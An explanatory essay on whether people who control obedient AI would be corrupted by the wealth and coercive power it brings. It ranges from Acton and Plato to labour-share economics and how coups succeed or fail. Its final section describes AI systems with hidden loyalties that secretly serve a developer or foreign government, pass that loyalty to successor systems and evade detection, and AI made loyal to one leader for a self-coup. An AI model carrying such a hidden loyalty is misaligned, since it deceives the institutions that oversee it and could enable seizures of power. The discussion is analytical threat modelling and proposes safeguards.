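# Whether concentrated control over AI-generated wealth and coercive power corrupts its holders

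## What it would mean for control over AI to corrupt the people who hold it

The saying that power corrupts, usually applied to rulers, means that commanding others or owning a great deal makes people worse. Philosophers and historians have argued over it with tyrants, popes and kings in mind, and artificial intelligence now gives them a new case. If AI systems came to do most of the work that people do for pay and that soldiers, police and officials do for governments, whoever directed those systems could be rich and obeyed while needing almost nothing from anyone else, a position no ruler has quite been in before.

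In the sense used here, holding power corrupts someone when it makes their character, conduct or judgement worse, which is a separate matter from bribery.

### The situation in question

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. In their extreme case, AI lets a single actor or a small group severely disempower a majority of people, in a self-reinforcing arrangement that nobody can contest or reverse. As evidence of existing concentration, they report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. All of these firms still need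 customers, staff and the permission of governments. Nobody yet has the extreme power Stead and Hobbs describe, but the figures show where it might begin.

Three assumptions make control over AI a clean test of what power does to people. First, the AI is obedient, meaning that it reliably does whatever the person controlling it intends. Second, it can replace most human work, including the work of making others comply. Third, only a few people, called holders, direct it. The AI does not have to be a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, though a holder who had one would be much harder to dislodge.

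The assumption that AI systems obey the people who control them is the one most open to doubt. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that do things their makers never wanted. But even if engineers solved that problem completely, the danger of concentrated power would remain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats that danger as a separate risk, one that includes "cases in which the technology behaves as its operators intend". If we assume obedience, then anything terrible that happens does so because a person wanted it, allowed it, or misunderstood what was going on.

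The assumption that AI is obedient also removes human disobedience as a check on power, one that people have relied on without always noticing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to the history of nuclear weapons, where human control was necessary to avoid a world war, and asks whether military AI could permit that kind of human disobedience. The answer depends on whether the disobedience serves the commander's intentions. An officer who ignores an order because he suspects a false alarm is probably doing what his commander would have wanted, and an AI that follows intentions could do the same. But an officer who refuses to fire on a crowd is defying what his commander wants, which an obedient AI by definition can't do.

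Ordinary people lose their leverage in much the same way. Stead and Hobbs call this "human redundancy" and argue that people have kept a stake in the institutions they live under because those institutions needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the point to governments, which would respond far less to citizens whose support they no longer needed.

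None of this yet shows that the holders would do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Human redundancy is a reason to expect those means to fail. The most familiar explanation of how influence becomes harmful is that power corrupts, but this is vaguer than it sounds.

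### Wealth and coercive power

A holder might have great wealth, great coercive power, or both. Coercive power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, through armies, police and surveillance. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) draws a similar line, assigning law enforcement, surveillance and coercion to the state, and pricing, product design and targeted marketing to the firm. A rich holder who pays for a town's hospital can stop paying, but would need force to stop the townspeople from opening another one.

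Wealth turns into force when a government depends on what a private owner controls. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes the beginnings of this. The cost of computing shuts universities and small organisations out of frontier AI, so a few large firms end up with the capability, and states then rely on those firms for infrastructure and for technology with both civil and military uses. Stead and Hobbs think an owner of indispensable AI infrastructure could dictate terms to governments and resist regulation. In the extreme case, the owner would order obedient machines to build weapons and guard the data centres.

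Force can be turned into wealth more directly, since a government can tax the AI companies or take them over. Stead and Hobbs list seizure through policy, force or coercion among the ways that control of AI could change hands almost instantly. They call the recent dispute between Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and the US Department of War a "warning shot".

Turning coercive power into wealth is probably easier than turning wealth into coercive power. The value of property depends on the courts and police that protect it, so a rich person without force keeps his wealth only as long as those with force allow it. Both conversions have been limited by the need for other people's cooperation. Mercenaries had to accept the pay, and the engineers of a confiscated factory had to keep turning up for work. If obedient AI replaced the mercenaries and engineers, wealth and coercive power would still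 be distinct, but a holder of either could get the other much more easily.

### Lord Acton's sentence

The best-known version of the saying, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from a quarrel about how to write history. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton harshly reviewed two new volumes of a history of the papacy by Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and Cambridge professor, for a journal that Creighton himself edited. They then exchanged letters (*Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, 1887). Creighton had suggested that historians should not look down on people in authority out of a sense of their own righteousness. In the letter that contains the famous line, dated 5 April, Acton refused to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. He held that any presumption should run against holders of power and grow with their power. Courts could rarely reach such people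 in their lifetimes, so he thought the judgement of historians had to make up for it.

Acton wrote that power "tends to" corrupt, which allows for exceptions and for other forces that push the opposite way. People often drop those words. Truthdig's *Robert Caro, LBJ and the Pursuit of Power* quotes Caro, a biographer, remembering that he was taught "all power corrupts". However, Acton put no such hedge on his claim that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and in the next sentence he wrote of "the tendency or the certainty of corruption by authority". A holder of obedient AI would come closer to absolute power than anyone Acton had studied, so the hedge gives little reason to expect that holder to escape corruption.

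Acton was proposing a rule for judging the dead when he wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely", and he supported it with examples. Elizabeth I, if the reports were true, asked a gaoler to murder Mary Stuart, and William III ordered his minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. Acton did not compare rulers with similar people who never ruled. None of his rulers held absolute power in the sense relevant here, since they all needed soldiers, taxpayers and courtiers. His claim about absolute power, which bears most directly on AI, is therefore an extrapolation.

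Creighton replied four days later. He agreed that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of people. But their acts depend on the force behind them, he wrote, and so "there is generally a point fixed below which they cannot sink with impunity". He also suspected that tolerance is only the recognition of a necessity when several parties balance one another, rather than a virtue in the person who practises it. If he was right on both counts, much of what looks like decency in rulers comes from the people around them, and rulers whose force came from obedient machines would no longer have that limit on how badly they could act.

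### Five claims in one saying

Acton and Creighton were arguing about several things at once, and so are most people who use the phrase. "Power corrupts" can express at least five claims:

1. Power changes its holder's character for the worse.
2. Power removes the penalties that kept an unchanged character in check.
3. Power attracts bad people, or lets more of them through.
4. Power cuts its holder off from the truth.
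5. Power harms other people even when its holder stays decent.

All five appear in the letters, though neither man distinguished them. Acton wrote of corruption by authority, which is a change of character, and of the "want of legal responsibility", which is a missing penalty. His remark that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have only influence, is closer to selection, in which certain kinds of people come to hold power in the first place. Creighton thought that statesmen rarely see questions in concrete terms. He also thought that men who punished heresy because they conscientiously believed it to be a crime might have made an intellectual mistake without committing a moral one, though the harm to the people they burned was the same.

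Three of the five claims strictly describe corruption, because in them power worsens the holder's character, conduct or judgement. Selection doesn't, because the holder was bad beforehand, and neither does harm by a decent holder. But all five matter to anyone who wants to know whether to fear a small group of people who control AI.

### The ring of Gyges

Changed character and missing penalties are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they produce the same behaviour. A thought experiment in Book 2 of Plato's *The Republic* separates them. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells of Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, who takes a ring from a corpse and finds that turning it inwards makes him invisible. He then seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

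Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man, and predicts that both men would soon behave the same way. On the view he is presenting, people would most like to do wrong unpunished and would least like to suffer wrong without redress. Laws are a compromise between the two, which people accept because they are too weak to do better. So "wherever any one thinks that he can safely be unjust, there he is unjust". Glaucon says he doesn't hold this view himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Plato answers, as the philosopher Spencer Case explains in *Why be Moral?* (2022), that people should do right even when they have no punishment to fear. Someone could accept this claim about what people have reason to do and still think that Glaucon correctly predicted what most of them would do.

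On Glaucon's account, the ring leads its wearer to act unjustly just by removing the risk of being caught. It gives him no new desires and doesn't weaken his scruples. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus makes the same assumption when he says that a man who condemns injustice because he is weak "immediately becomes unjust" once he obtains power.

Timing can help distinguish power that corrupts its holders from power that only frees them from fear of punishment. Lifting a penalty should change people's conduct about as soon as they notice it has gone, whereas character presumably takes time to spoil. The two should also differ when the power is taken away. Someone whose character never changed will behave well again out of fear, but someone whom power has altered will stay altered, or at least recover slowly.

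Plato describes that other process as well. In Book 9 of *The Republic*, Socrates says that the tyrant "grows worse from having power", becoming more jealous, faithless and friendless than he was. The same passage also describes selection, since the people who raise up a tyrant pick the man who already has the most of the tyrant in his soul. Plato's tyrant is also frightened. He lives like a prisoner, surrounded by enemies and obliged to flatter the vilest of his subjects, so some of his decline may be due to fear rather than power. The contrary thesis about AI starts from that possibility and holds that secure power, which its holder has no realistic fear of losing, would improve people over time.

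After decades spent on the lives of the New York planner Robert Moses and President Lyndon Johnson, Caro reached a conclusion close to Glaucon's in the story of the ring. "Power reveals," he says in Smithsonian magazine's *Rifling Through the Archives With Legendary Historian Robert Caro*. People hide what they want while they are climbing, and show it once they have power. Unlike Glaucon, Caro allows that what they show may be admirable. Telling whether power revealed or changed a person requires knowing what they wanted beforehand, and Caro has looked for that kind of evidence. He and his wife moved to the Texas Hill Country for three years to understand where Johnson came from. But he bases his conclusion mainly on two men, both of whom depended on other people's votes, money or labour.

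### One closed hospital, five explanations

Suppose a woman who controls many AI systems pays for the hospital in a town of twenty thousand people. The town has little other income. After nine years she stops paying, and the hospital closes.

Perhaps power changed her. She used to walk the wards and remember the nurses' names, but after nine years of never hearing "no", she is bored by other people's troubles. If so, the remedy is to limit how long anyone holds such a position and to keep holders among equals who can refuse them things.

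Alternatively, she never cared, and paid for the hospital only because closing it would have meant strikes, a hostile press and a vote to tax her. None of those can hurt her any more. In that case, improving her character would be a waste of effort, and the town needs courts, taxes or elections that can constrain her.

If selection is the explanation, the decisive event came before the nine years began, when she won control by pushing out two partners who would have kept the hospital open. That contest favoured whoever was readier to push the others out. Removing her would achieve little if her successor won control the same way, so the remedy would be to change how people come to direct AI systems.

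She may also have believed that the town didn't need the hospital. Her staff like to bring good news, and her AI has learned that she prefers short, cheerful reports. The AI's obedience doesn't prevent this, because it gives her what she wants, and she has never wanted to hear about waiting lists. The remedy in this case is information she can't filter, such as reports from inspectors she can't dismiss.

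Finally, she may be as kind as ever and perfectly well informed. She has moved the money to a vaccination programme elsewhere that saves more lives per dollar, and she may even be right to do so. But the people of the town had no say in the decision and have nowhere to appeal. Philosophers call this condition domination, and the town was subject to it even while the hospital was open. A hospital of their own would help them, as would an income that doesn't depend on her judgement.

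These remedies can conflict. Short terms of office give power less time to corrupt anyone, but they also mean more contests for the position, which is harmful if the contests favour ruthless people. If the contrary thesis is true, short terms do further damage by keeping every holder afraid of losing power. All five remedies also need somebody other than the holder to apply them. A holder with wealth alone might have to accept them, but one who also controlled the police and the army could refuse, so the town would need its protections in place before she gained that control.

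## How AI could concentrate wealth without relying on workers

In the hospital example, one woman was rich enough to keep a town going and needed nothing from its residents. Rich people in the past were rarely so independent. A mill owner needed spinners and a landlord needed tenants, so much of the income from their property went to the people who worked it. The labour share is the fraction of national income that people earn by working. The rest goes to the owners of land and of capital, which is anything people have built to produce other things, such as machinery, data centres and software. A holder could grow rich without workers if AI let capital do the work by itself.

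### What happens when machines stop needing people

Until now, more capital has usually been good for workers. A carpenter with a hammer builds much more than one without, but a third hammer adds almost nothing because she has only two hands. When owners buy machines faster than the workforce grows, each new machine earns them less, while each worker has better equipment and can earn a higher wage. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that this is why the owners' share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

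Whether that continues depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with equipment when wages rise relative to the cost of equipment. In his reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is about two. If they used only 5% more, it would be about one half.

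As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one, and falls if it is below one. Suppose capital receives 40% of income and workers receive 60%, and capital per worker then doubles. With an elasticity of one half, the return on each machine falls to a quarter of its earlier level relative to wages. Total capital income therefore halves relative to total wages, and the capital share drops to 25%. With an elasticity of two, the relative return falls by less than a third, and the capital share rises to about 49%.

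Most evidence from the past puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robust evidence for the United States that capital does not easily replace labour. They add that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. But a robot that can do a carpenter's job doesn't need a worker to operate it. The hundredth robot could be nearly as useful as the first, and owners could keep adding robots without bidding up wages.

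The effect on everyone else depends on who owns the capital. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. As income moves from wages to capital, its distribution comes to look like that of wealth.

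### A worked example

A hypothetical country has a national income of 100, measured in what it can buy. Workers receive 60 in wages and capital owners receive 40. The poorer half of the population earns 20% of the wages and owns 2% of the capital. AI then cuts wages' share of income from 60% to 10%.

| | National income | Poorer half's wages | Poorer half's income from capital | Poorer half's total |
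|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share 60% | 100 | 12 | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Labour share 10%, same output | 100 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Labour share 10%, fivefold output | 500 | 10 | 9 | 19 |

If the poorer half's share of total income falls from 12.8% to 3.8% and output stays the same, the poorer half loses 70% of its income. Output has to grow to about 3.4 times its original level for the poorer half to break even. If output grows fivefold, the poorer half's income rises by almost half, but the richer half gets about twenty-five times as much as the poorer half, up from about seven times.

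So the poorer half's income can rise while falling relative to the richer half's. Absolute income determines whether people can pay for food and medicine, but relative income matters for anything that stays scarce however rich the country gets, such as well-located land or influence over an election.

People in the poorer half who live on wages alone do worse than that half's average. Even with fivefold growth, total wages fall from 60 to 50, and the poorer half's wages fall from 12 to 10. All of that half's gain comes from its 2% of the capital, so someone who lives on wages alone ends up about a sixth poorer.

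Much of what poorer people own might not benefit from the boom either. Trammell and Patel point out that about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is real estate, mostly ordinary homes, which are no use for building or running AI. If the poorer half in the example received only 1% of capital income, its total would be 14.5 instead of 19.

### The labour share today

The American labour share has already fallen a long way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% of non-farm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure is preliminary, and the Bureau has since revised the previous quarter's figure up from 52.8%. The share was 65% in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, and 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, so nearly all of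 the decline has come in this century. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

AI probably explains little of this decline so far. *Workers’ share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, uses figures from the consultancy EY-Parthenon. It attributes the productivity gains behind the decline mostly to a decade of earlier automation, to capital spending, and to firms hiring less because they had taken on too many people after the pandemic. The fall of eleven points since 2000 should not be treated as the start of the process in the worked example, which requires a fall of fifty.

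### Whether the gap would keep widening

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless strong redistribution or a shock such as a war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past, because each new machine lowered the return on the others, but would probably be true in a future where machines do all the work.

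Trammell and Patel think that if everyone in that future saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a very high level, such as 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich went on saving more and investing better, the gap would keep growing. Private firms, whose shares most ordinary savers can't buy, already hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. Fortunes would also change hands less often. Today a founder without much money can take business from an old company, but if an AI founded the companies, the profits would go to whoever already owned the AI. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been importing equipment for workers who had too little of it.

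Other writers on AI argue that exceptional work is currently hard to buy, even with a lot of money. A rich person who isn't a good engineer struggles to tell who is, there are few very good ones, and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX left it far behind. With an AI that could do the engineering, an owner could run as many copies as he could pay for the computers to support, and they would work on whatever he chose.

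If AI could replace workers, money would buy results more reliably than it ever has, while people without capital could no longer trade their labour for money and influence. People who start with little and become rich or powerful usually do so through exceptional work, such as founding a company or making a discovery. If AI did that work better, whoever owned capital at the time of the change could stay on top permanently. Politics might be a partial exception, since voters may insist on human candidates. Nobody would have to be poor in such a society. A government could pay everyone a comfortable basic income, and still almost nobody could change their position.

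Albrecht thinks a rising capital share is plausible but objects to the claim that the labour share would fall to zero. That could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people, with no task left in which people had even a relative advantage. Otherwise capital would have to grow without limit, which requires the return on each additional machine to stay above the return savers require plus the machine's annual depreciation. Fast progress raises depreciation, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year. If savers require a 3% return, every new machine would have to return more than 33% a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital owners taking 70% or 80% of income.

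He may well be right, but the poorer half would still lose heavily. In the worked example, with a labour share of 30% and no growth, it would get 7.4 out of 100, down from 12.8.

thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, a blogger's collection of replies, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, and rejects the assumptions. Among the people he quotes is the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI with such abilities would still be under human control and under the property law of 2025. The doubt about control goes away if the AI is obedient. The doubt about property is harder to dismiss, given how much wealth depends on the protection of those with force.

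### Work that people would still want from people

Thompson also doubts that human work would lose its value. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises his argument that people found new and valuable things to do when farming stopped needing most of them. Trammell and Patel accept part of this. If AI made most things cheap but some still needed human labour, spending would shift towards those, and labour's share of income could even rise.

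However, farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, and in this scenario AI can do them all. The only work left for people would be work that customers specifically want a human to do. Some people would presumably pay for a human nurse or footballer even if a robot were better.

If a fifth of all spending in the fivefold economy went on work of that kind, the labour share would be 20% and the poorer half would get 28, more than twice its original income. But those wages would depend on what the people with the money wanted to buy. Trammell and Patel argue that the largest fortunes would end up with people who saved nearly everything, and in a reply that thezvi reproduces, Patel says he doesn't see why sports and restaurants would hold back the growth of capital. If the rich spent most of their money on more robots, they would employ few people in jobs such as nursing.

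### Whether owners need customers

Another common reply is that owners can't let everyone else become poor, because somebody has to buy their products. Saint-Paul (2025) models this in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. Consumers buy goods in a fixed order, necessities first, until their money runs out. Anyone can make any good by an old, labour-intensive method. Each good also has a modern method that uses less labour per item but needs a fixed staff of skilled workers. A single owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, controls each modern method, charges what the old method would cost and keeps the difference.

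When AI replaces skilled workers, an oligarch who makes bread saves their wages and keeps his sales, because everyone still buys bread. But an oligarch who makes dishwashers may lose his market, because those workers were his customers.

Saint-Paul assumes that the oligarchs control policy and describes two ways they could keep up demand. They can block or limit AI to preserve skilled jobs, which he calls post-Fordism, or they can allow AI, tax their own profits and pay everyone a basic income.

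A simple example shows why they disagree. Suppose a worker earns 10 from unskilled labour, and every good sells for 1, half of which is profit. Without a tax, each worker buys ten goods and the oligarchs make 5 per worker. A 40% tax on profits, paid out as a basic income, raises the worker's income to 12.5. The maker of the twelfth good, who used to sell nothing, now makes 0.3 per worker after tax. But the oligarchs as a group make only 3.75, because the tax takes 2.5 per worker and the extra sales add only 1.25 in profit.

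The outcome therefore depends on who decides. If a single oligarch sets policy and makes something well down the list, he will usually choose a basic income just large enough for people to afford his product. He will block AI only if the government can't collect enough tax to pay for it. If the oligarchs compete by lobbying, the policy that gives them the highest combined profits wins. If their lobbying also sets the tax rate, that policy is AI with no redistribution. They would lobby to block AI only if they expected it to bring a high tax rate.

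In Saint-Paul's model, the need for customers thus gives owners a weak reason to share their wealth, and the model probably overstates it. His AI replaces only skilled workers, so ordinary people still have some wages to spend. He also treats owners' own purchases as negligible, but an owner who wanted rockets and data centres could keep his machines busy without selling to the public. Saint-Paul leaves out generosity, so the model has no bearing on whether owners would share for other reasons.

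He also assumes that no rival can use AI to break into an oligarch's market. If rivals could, they would undercut the oligarch, and the savings from AI would reach customers as lower prices. Such competition could stop any one AI company from becoming a holder, though a few firms control most of the chips and computing power that a newcomer would need. Competition would do less to protect the labour share. It removes a monopolist's extra profit, but a machine in a competitive market still earns its owner a return because it is useful. If production needed only machines, owners as a class would take nearly all the income however hard they competed.

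### Who owns the companies and who controls them

A falling labour share would hurt much less if ordinary people owned the machines. With a quarter of the capital, the poorer half in the example would get 24.5 out of 100 even with no growth, nearly double its starting income. In the United States, though, 42% of people held no shares in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel. They warn that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could essentially never rebuild it, because its members would earn no wages. They suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people spend their capital.

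Owning shares in a company also does not mean directing it. In 2025, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the stock, because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, through the same kind of share. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 so that its non-profit foundation, which then held about a quarter of the company, appoints the directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board.

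At Meta and Alphabet, one or two people can outvote all other shareholders, and at OpenAI and Anthropic a small number of directors and trustees have the final say. Wide shareholding would spread the income from these companies without changing who controls them. If every citizen held an equal number of Meta's ordinary shares, they would all receive dividends, but Zuckerberg would still decide what its AI systems did.

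### Taxing the owners

Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, which they call essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. On paper, even a 10% tax on capital income would raise 45 in the fivefold economy. Shared equally among everyone, that would more than double the poorer half's income, from 19 to about 41.

Albrecht replies that the tax would fall on workers. Savers who require a certain return after tax will invest less until the return before tax rises enough to cover the tax as well. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages drop. This objection is serious while most people live on wages. In the starting economy, the same 10% tax would bring the poorer half only about 1.9, and a 16% fall in its wages would cancel that out. The objection is much weaker after the change, when the poorer half earns 10 in wages and would receive 22.5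 from the tax before paying its own small part. It would then gain even if its wages disappeared, as long as most of the capital stayed in place.

Capital would be hard to keep in one country. If machines no longer need skilled workers nearby, owners can build the next factory wherever taxes are lowest. When capital doubles every year, most of it can be abroad within a year or so. Trammell and Patel therefore want a worldwide tax, though they expect countries to find it harder to agree on one, partly because a tax haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Land can't move, but they estimate that all natural resources provide only around 5% of total income, too little for taxing them to hold down inequality for now. The economist Tom Holden, whom thezvi also quotes, would tax what the rich consume and leave their investments alone. That avoids discouraging saving, but an owner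 who spent little on himself would pay little tax and keep control of everything he had built.

These taxes work only if a government can make the owners pay. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become politically easier while democracy lasts, since governments would no longer have to reward hard work and people resent inherited wealth more than earned wealth. But they also note that a ruling elite with a robotic army could put down a revolution without popular support. Such an elite could also ignore these taxes.

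## How AI could concentrate force without relying on soldiers and officials

No ruling elite has a robotic army yet. Every ruler so far has needed soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to pay them, and any of these people can refuse. They seldom refuse together, so tyrants sometimes stay in power for decades. But anyone trying to seize power has to win over many of them within hours or days.

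### A coup as a coordination game

Coup plotters usually begin with a small part of the army. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene. The political scientist Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) why this can work. Most officers want to avoid fighting their own army and to end up on the winning side, so each one's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, a situation game theorists call a coordination game.

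Suppose that, compared with refusing, going along with a coup leaves a commander better off by 4 if it succeeds, because he is promoted instead of sacked, and worse off by 8 if it fails, because he faces a treason trial. He should go along only if he thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds, the point at which the expected gain (4 × 2/3) equals the expected loss (8 × 1/3).

A coup's chance of success depends on how many commanders go along. Each commander does best to join if he expects the others to join, since the coup then looks certain to succeed, and to refuse if he expects them to refuse. The same army, with the same opinion of its government, can therefore either join a coup or refuse. This is why plotters head for the broadcasting station to announce that they have already won.

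Officials can also defeat a coup, even after the army has failed to stop it. In March 1920 rebel troops marched into Berlin and made a right-wing politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Most of the army's leaders declined to defend the elected government, since that would have meant soldiers firing on soldiers, and the ministers fled. But civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank wouldn't give him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

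### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials cut off the telephones at President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and demanded that he declare a state of emergency. He refused. The next morning a committee of eight announced that he was ill and that his vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over. The committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, so it formally commanded the country's soldiers, police and spies.

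The committee sent tanks into Moscow but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest of the Soviet republics. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and declared the takeover unconstitutional. Television journalists managed to show this on the state evening news. Yanayev's hands visibly shook at a press conference the same day. An officer who had assumed that the committee would win now had reason to doubt it, and he knew that other officers had seen the same pictures.

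The committee planned to storm the parliament in the early hours of 21 August. A KGB commando unit called Alpha would lead the assault while paratroopers and interior ministry troops cleared a way through the crowd outside. Alpha's officers looked over the building and concluded that they could take it, but only by killing a great many people. They also resented the leaders in Moscow for denying that they had ordered the storming of the Vilnius television tower in January, which Alpha had joined and in which Soviet forces killed more than a dozen civilians. During the night they heard that the other units were hanging back, and Alpha did not move either. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. In the morning the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed the same day.

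The participants' later accounts differ on who refused first, and after the coup failed every officer had a reason to say he had refused. Conscience probably played some part, as did fear of a trial and a wish to see what the paratroopers would do. The order failed even though few who received it openly defied it.

Soldiers who refuse to attack a crowd can protect it only if enough of them refuse at once. When the Chinese leadership sent the army against protesters in Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops there. He went to prison, other commanders took his place, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more.

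### The same orders given to machines

If obedient AI had filled the posts below the committee in Moscow, the assault force would have attacked when ordered, whatever the paratroopers were doing. Neither fear of a trial nor the memory of Vilnius would have held it back. The system running the television news would have left out Yeltsin and his tank. In Berlin, an obedient system at the central bank would have paid Kapp. Secrecy would also have been easier to keep, because anyone plotters recruit might warn the government.

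Even if machines replaced soldiers, the plotters themselves could still call off an attack. Yazov called off the troops during the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, and he could have called off machines too. An obedient AI might even have given him a better estimate of the likely deaths than his staff did. But restraint would then depend on the consciences and nerves of a few people, who may be worse than average, instead of on thousands of separate decisions. If one person held all the control, there would be no fellow plotters who might back out.

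A coup could become easier even if only part of the army is automated. Suppose a coup succeeds if 60% of units go along, and that some units are machines that obey the plotters. If machines make up 20% of the army, the plotters need half of the human units. If machines make up 40%, they need a third, and at 60% they need none. Human commanders can see that as the machines' share rises, refusing is more likely to put them on the losing side, so they go along out of prudence. Hadshar reports that leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116. A seizure of power could come much sooner than either date, since it requires automating only the jobs whose holders could block it.

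Obedient machines could be used to defend a government as well as to overthrow one. If they obeyed the elected government and made up more than 40% of the same army, no plot among the human officers could reach 60%. Such machines would have fired on Kapp's troops without hesitation. Automating an army therefore strengthens whoever lawfully commands it, which might reduce the risk that a democracy's generals seize power but increase the risk that its president does.

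### How institutions could lose control of their AI

Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, wrote a paper on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, and discussed it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI that is loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

AI systems could be made loyal to one leader quite openly. Suppose a ministry replaces staff with AI systems, and its head wants them to follow his instructions, as his staff did. The staff also had duties to the law and the institution, and some would have resigned or complained to a court if told to break the law. If developers train the systems to obey only the person at the top, each replacement removes someone who might have objected. A leader who took office lawfully could then use the systems to escape the limits on his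 office, which political scientists call a self-coup.

Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against, because the officials in charge believe they have control. An AI system would behave as its buyers expected while secretly serving someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government. Hadshar compares such systems to human spies. The AI systems could also help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, so it could reach an army years after someone introduced it. Hadshar thinks outsiders would find a hidden loyalty very hard to detect if one company's AI were much more sophisticated than everyone else's.

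Exclusive access to advanced AI would give a small group the equivalent of an enormous expert staff that nobody else could match. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run, as 80,000 Hours points out. Anyone attempting something on that scale today has to convince a great many people that it is at least acceptable, but a group with a large enough AI workforce wouldn't have to. If AI systems then took over the work of improving AI, the leading developer might gain a lead its rivals couldn't close. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them, and they will have good reasons to hold back the most dangerous ones, so caution could lead to exclusive access as easily as ambition could.

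All three are institutional failures, and institutions can guard against them by deciding in advance whose orders military systems follow, paying independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and making sure that several bodies have access to the best systems. Hadshar hopes that militaries will be cautious, but she warns that competition or conflict between great powers might rush them into using AI systems.

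Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and this is the best reason to think the danger is remote. But all of those countries had armies and ministries staffed by people. If those people are part of the reason coups fail there, the record is weak evidence about a country that has replaced them with AI. Even someone who took over one country would still face other governments that make important decisions of their own.

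### Elections that continue but stop mattering

Hadshar also describes a route that needs no coup, in which people keep voting while a small group makes the important decisions. AI companies come to provide most of the government's revenue, so politicians lose much of their self-interested reason to keep ordinary people healthy, educated and content. Voters don't object, because they are getting richer. In the scenario she described to 80,000 Hours, the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody else believes.

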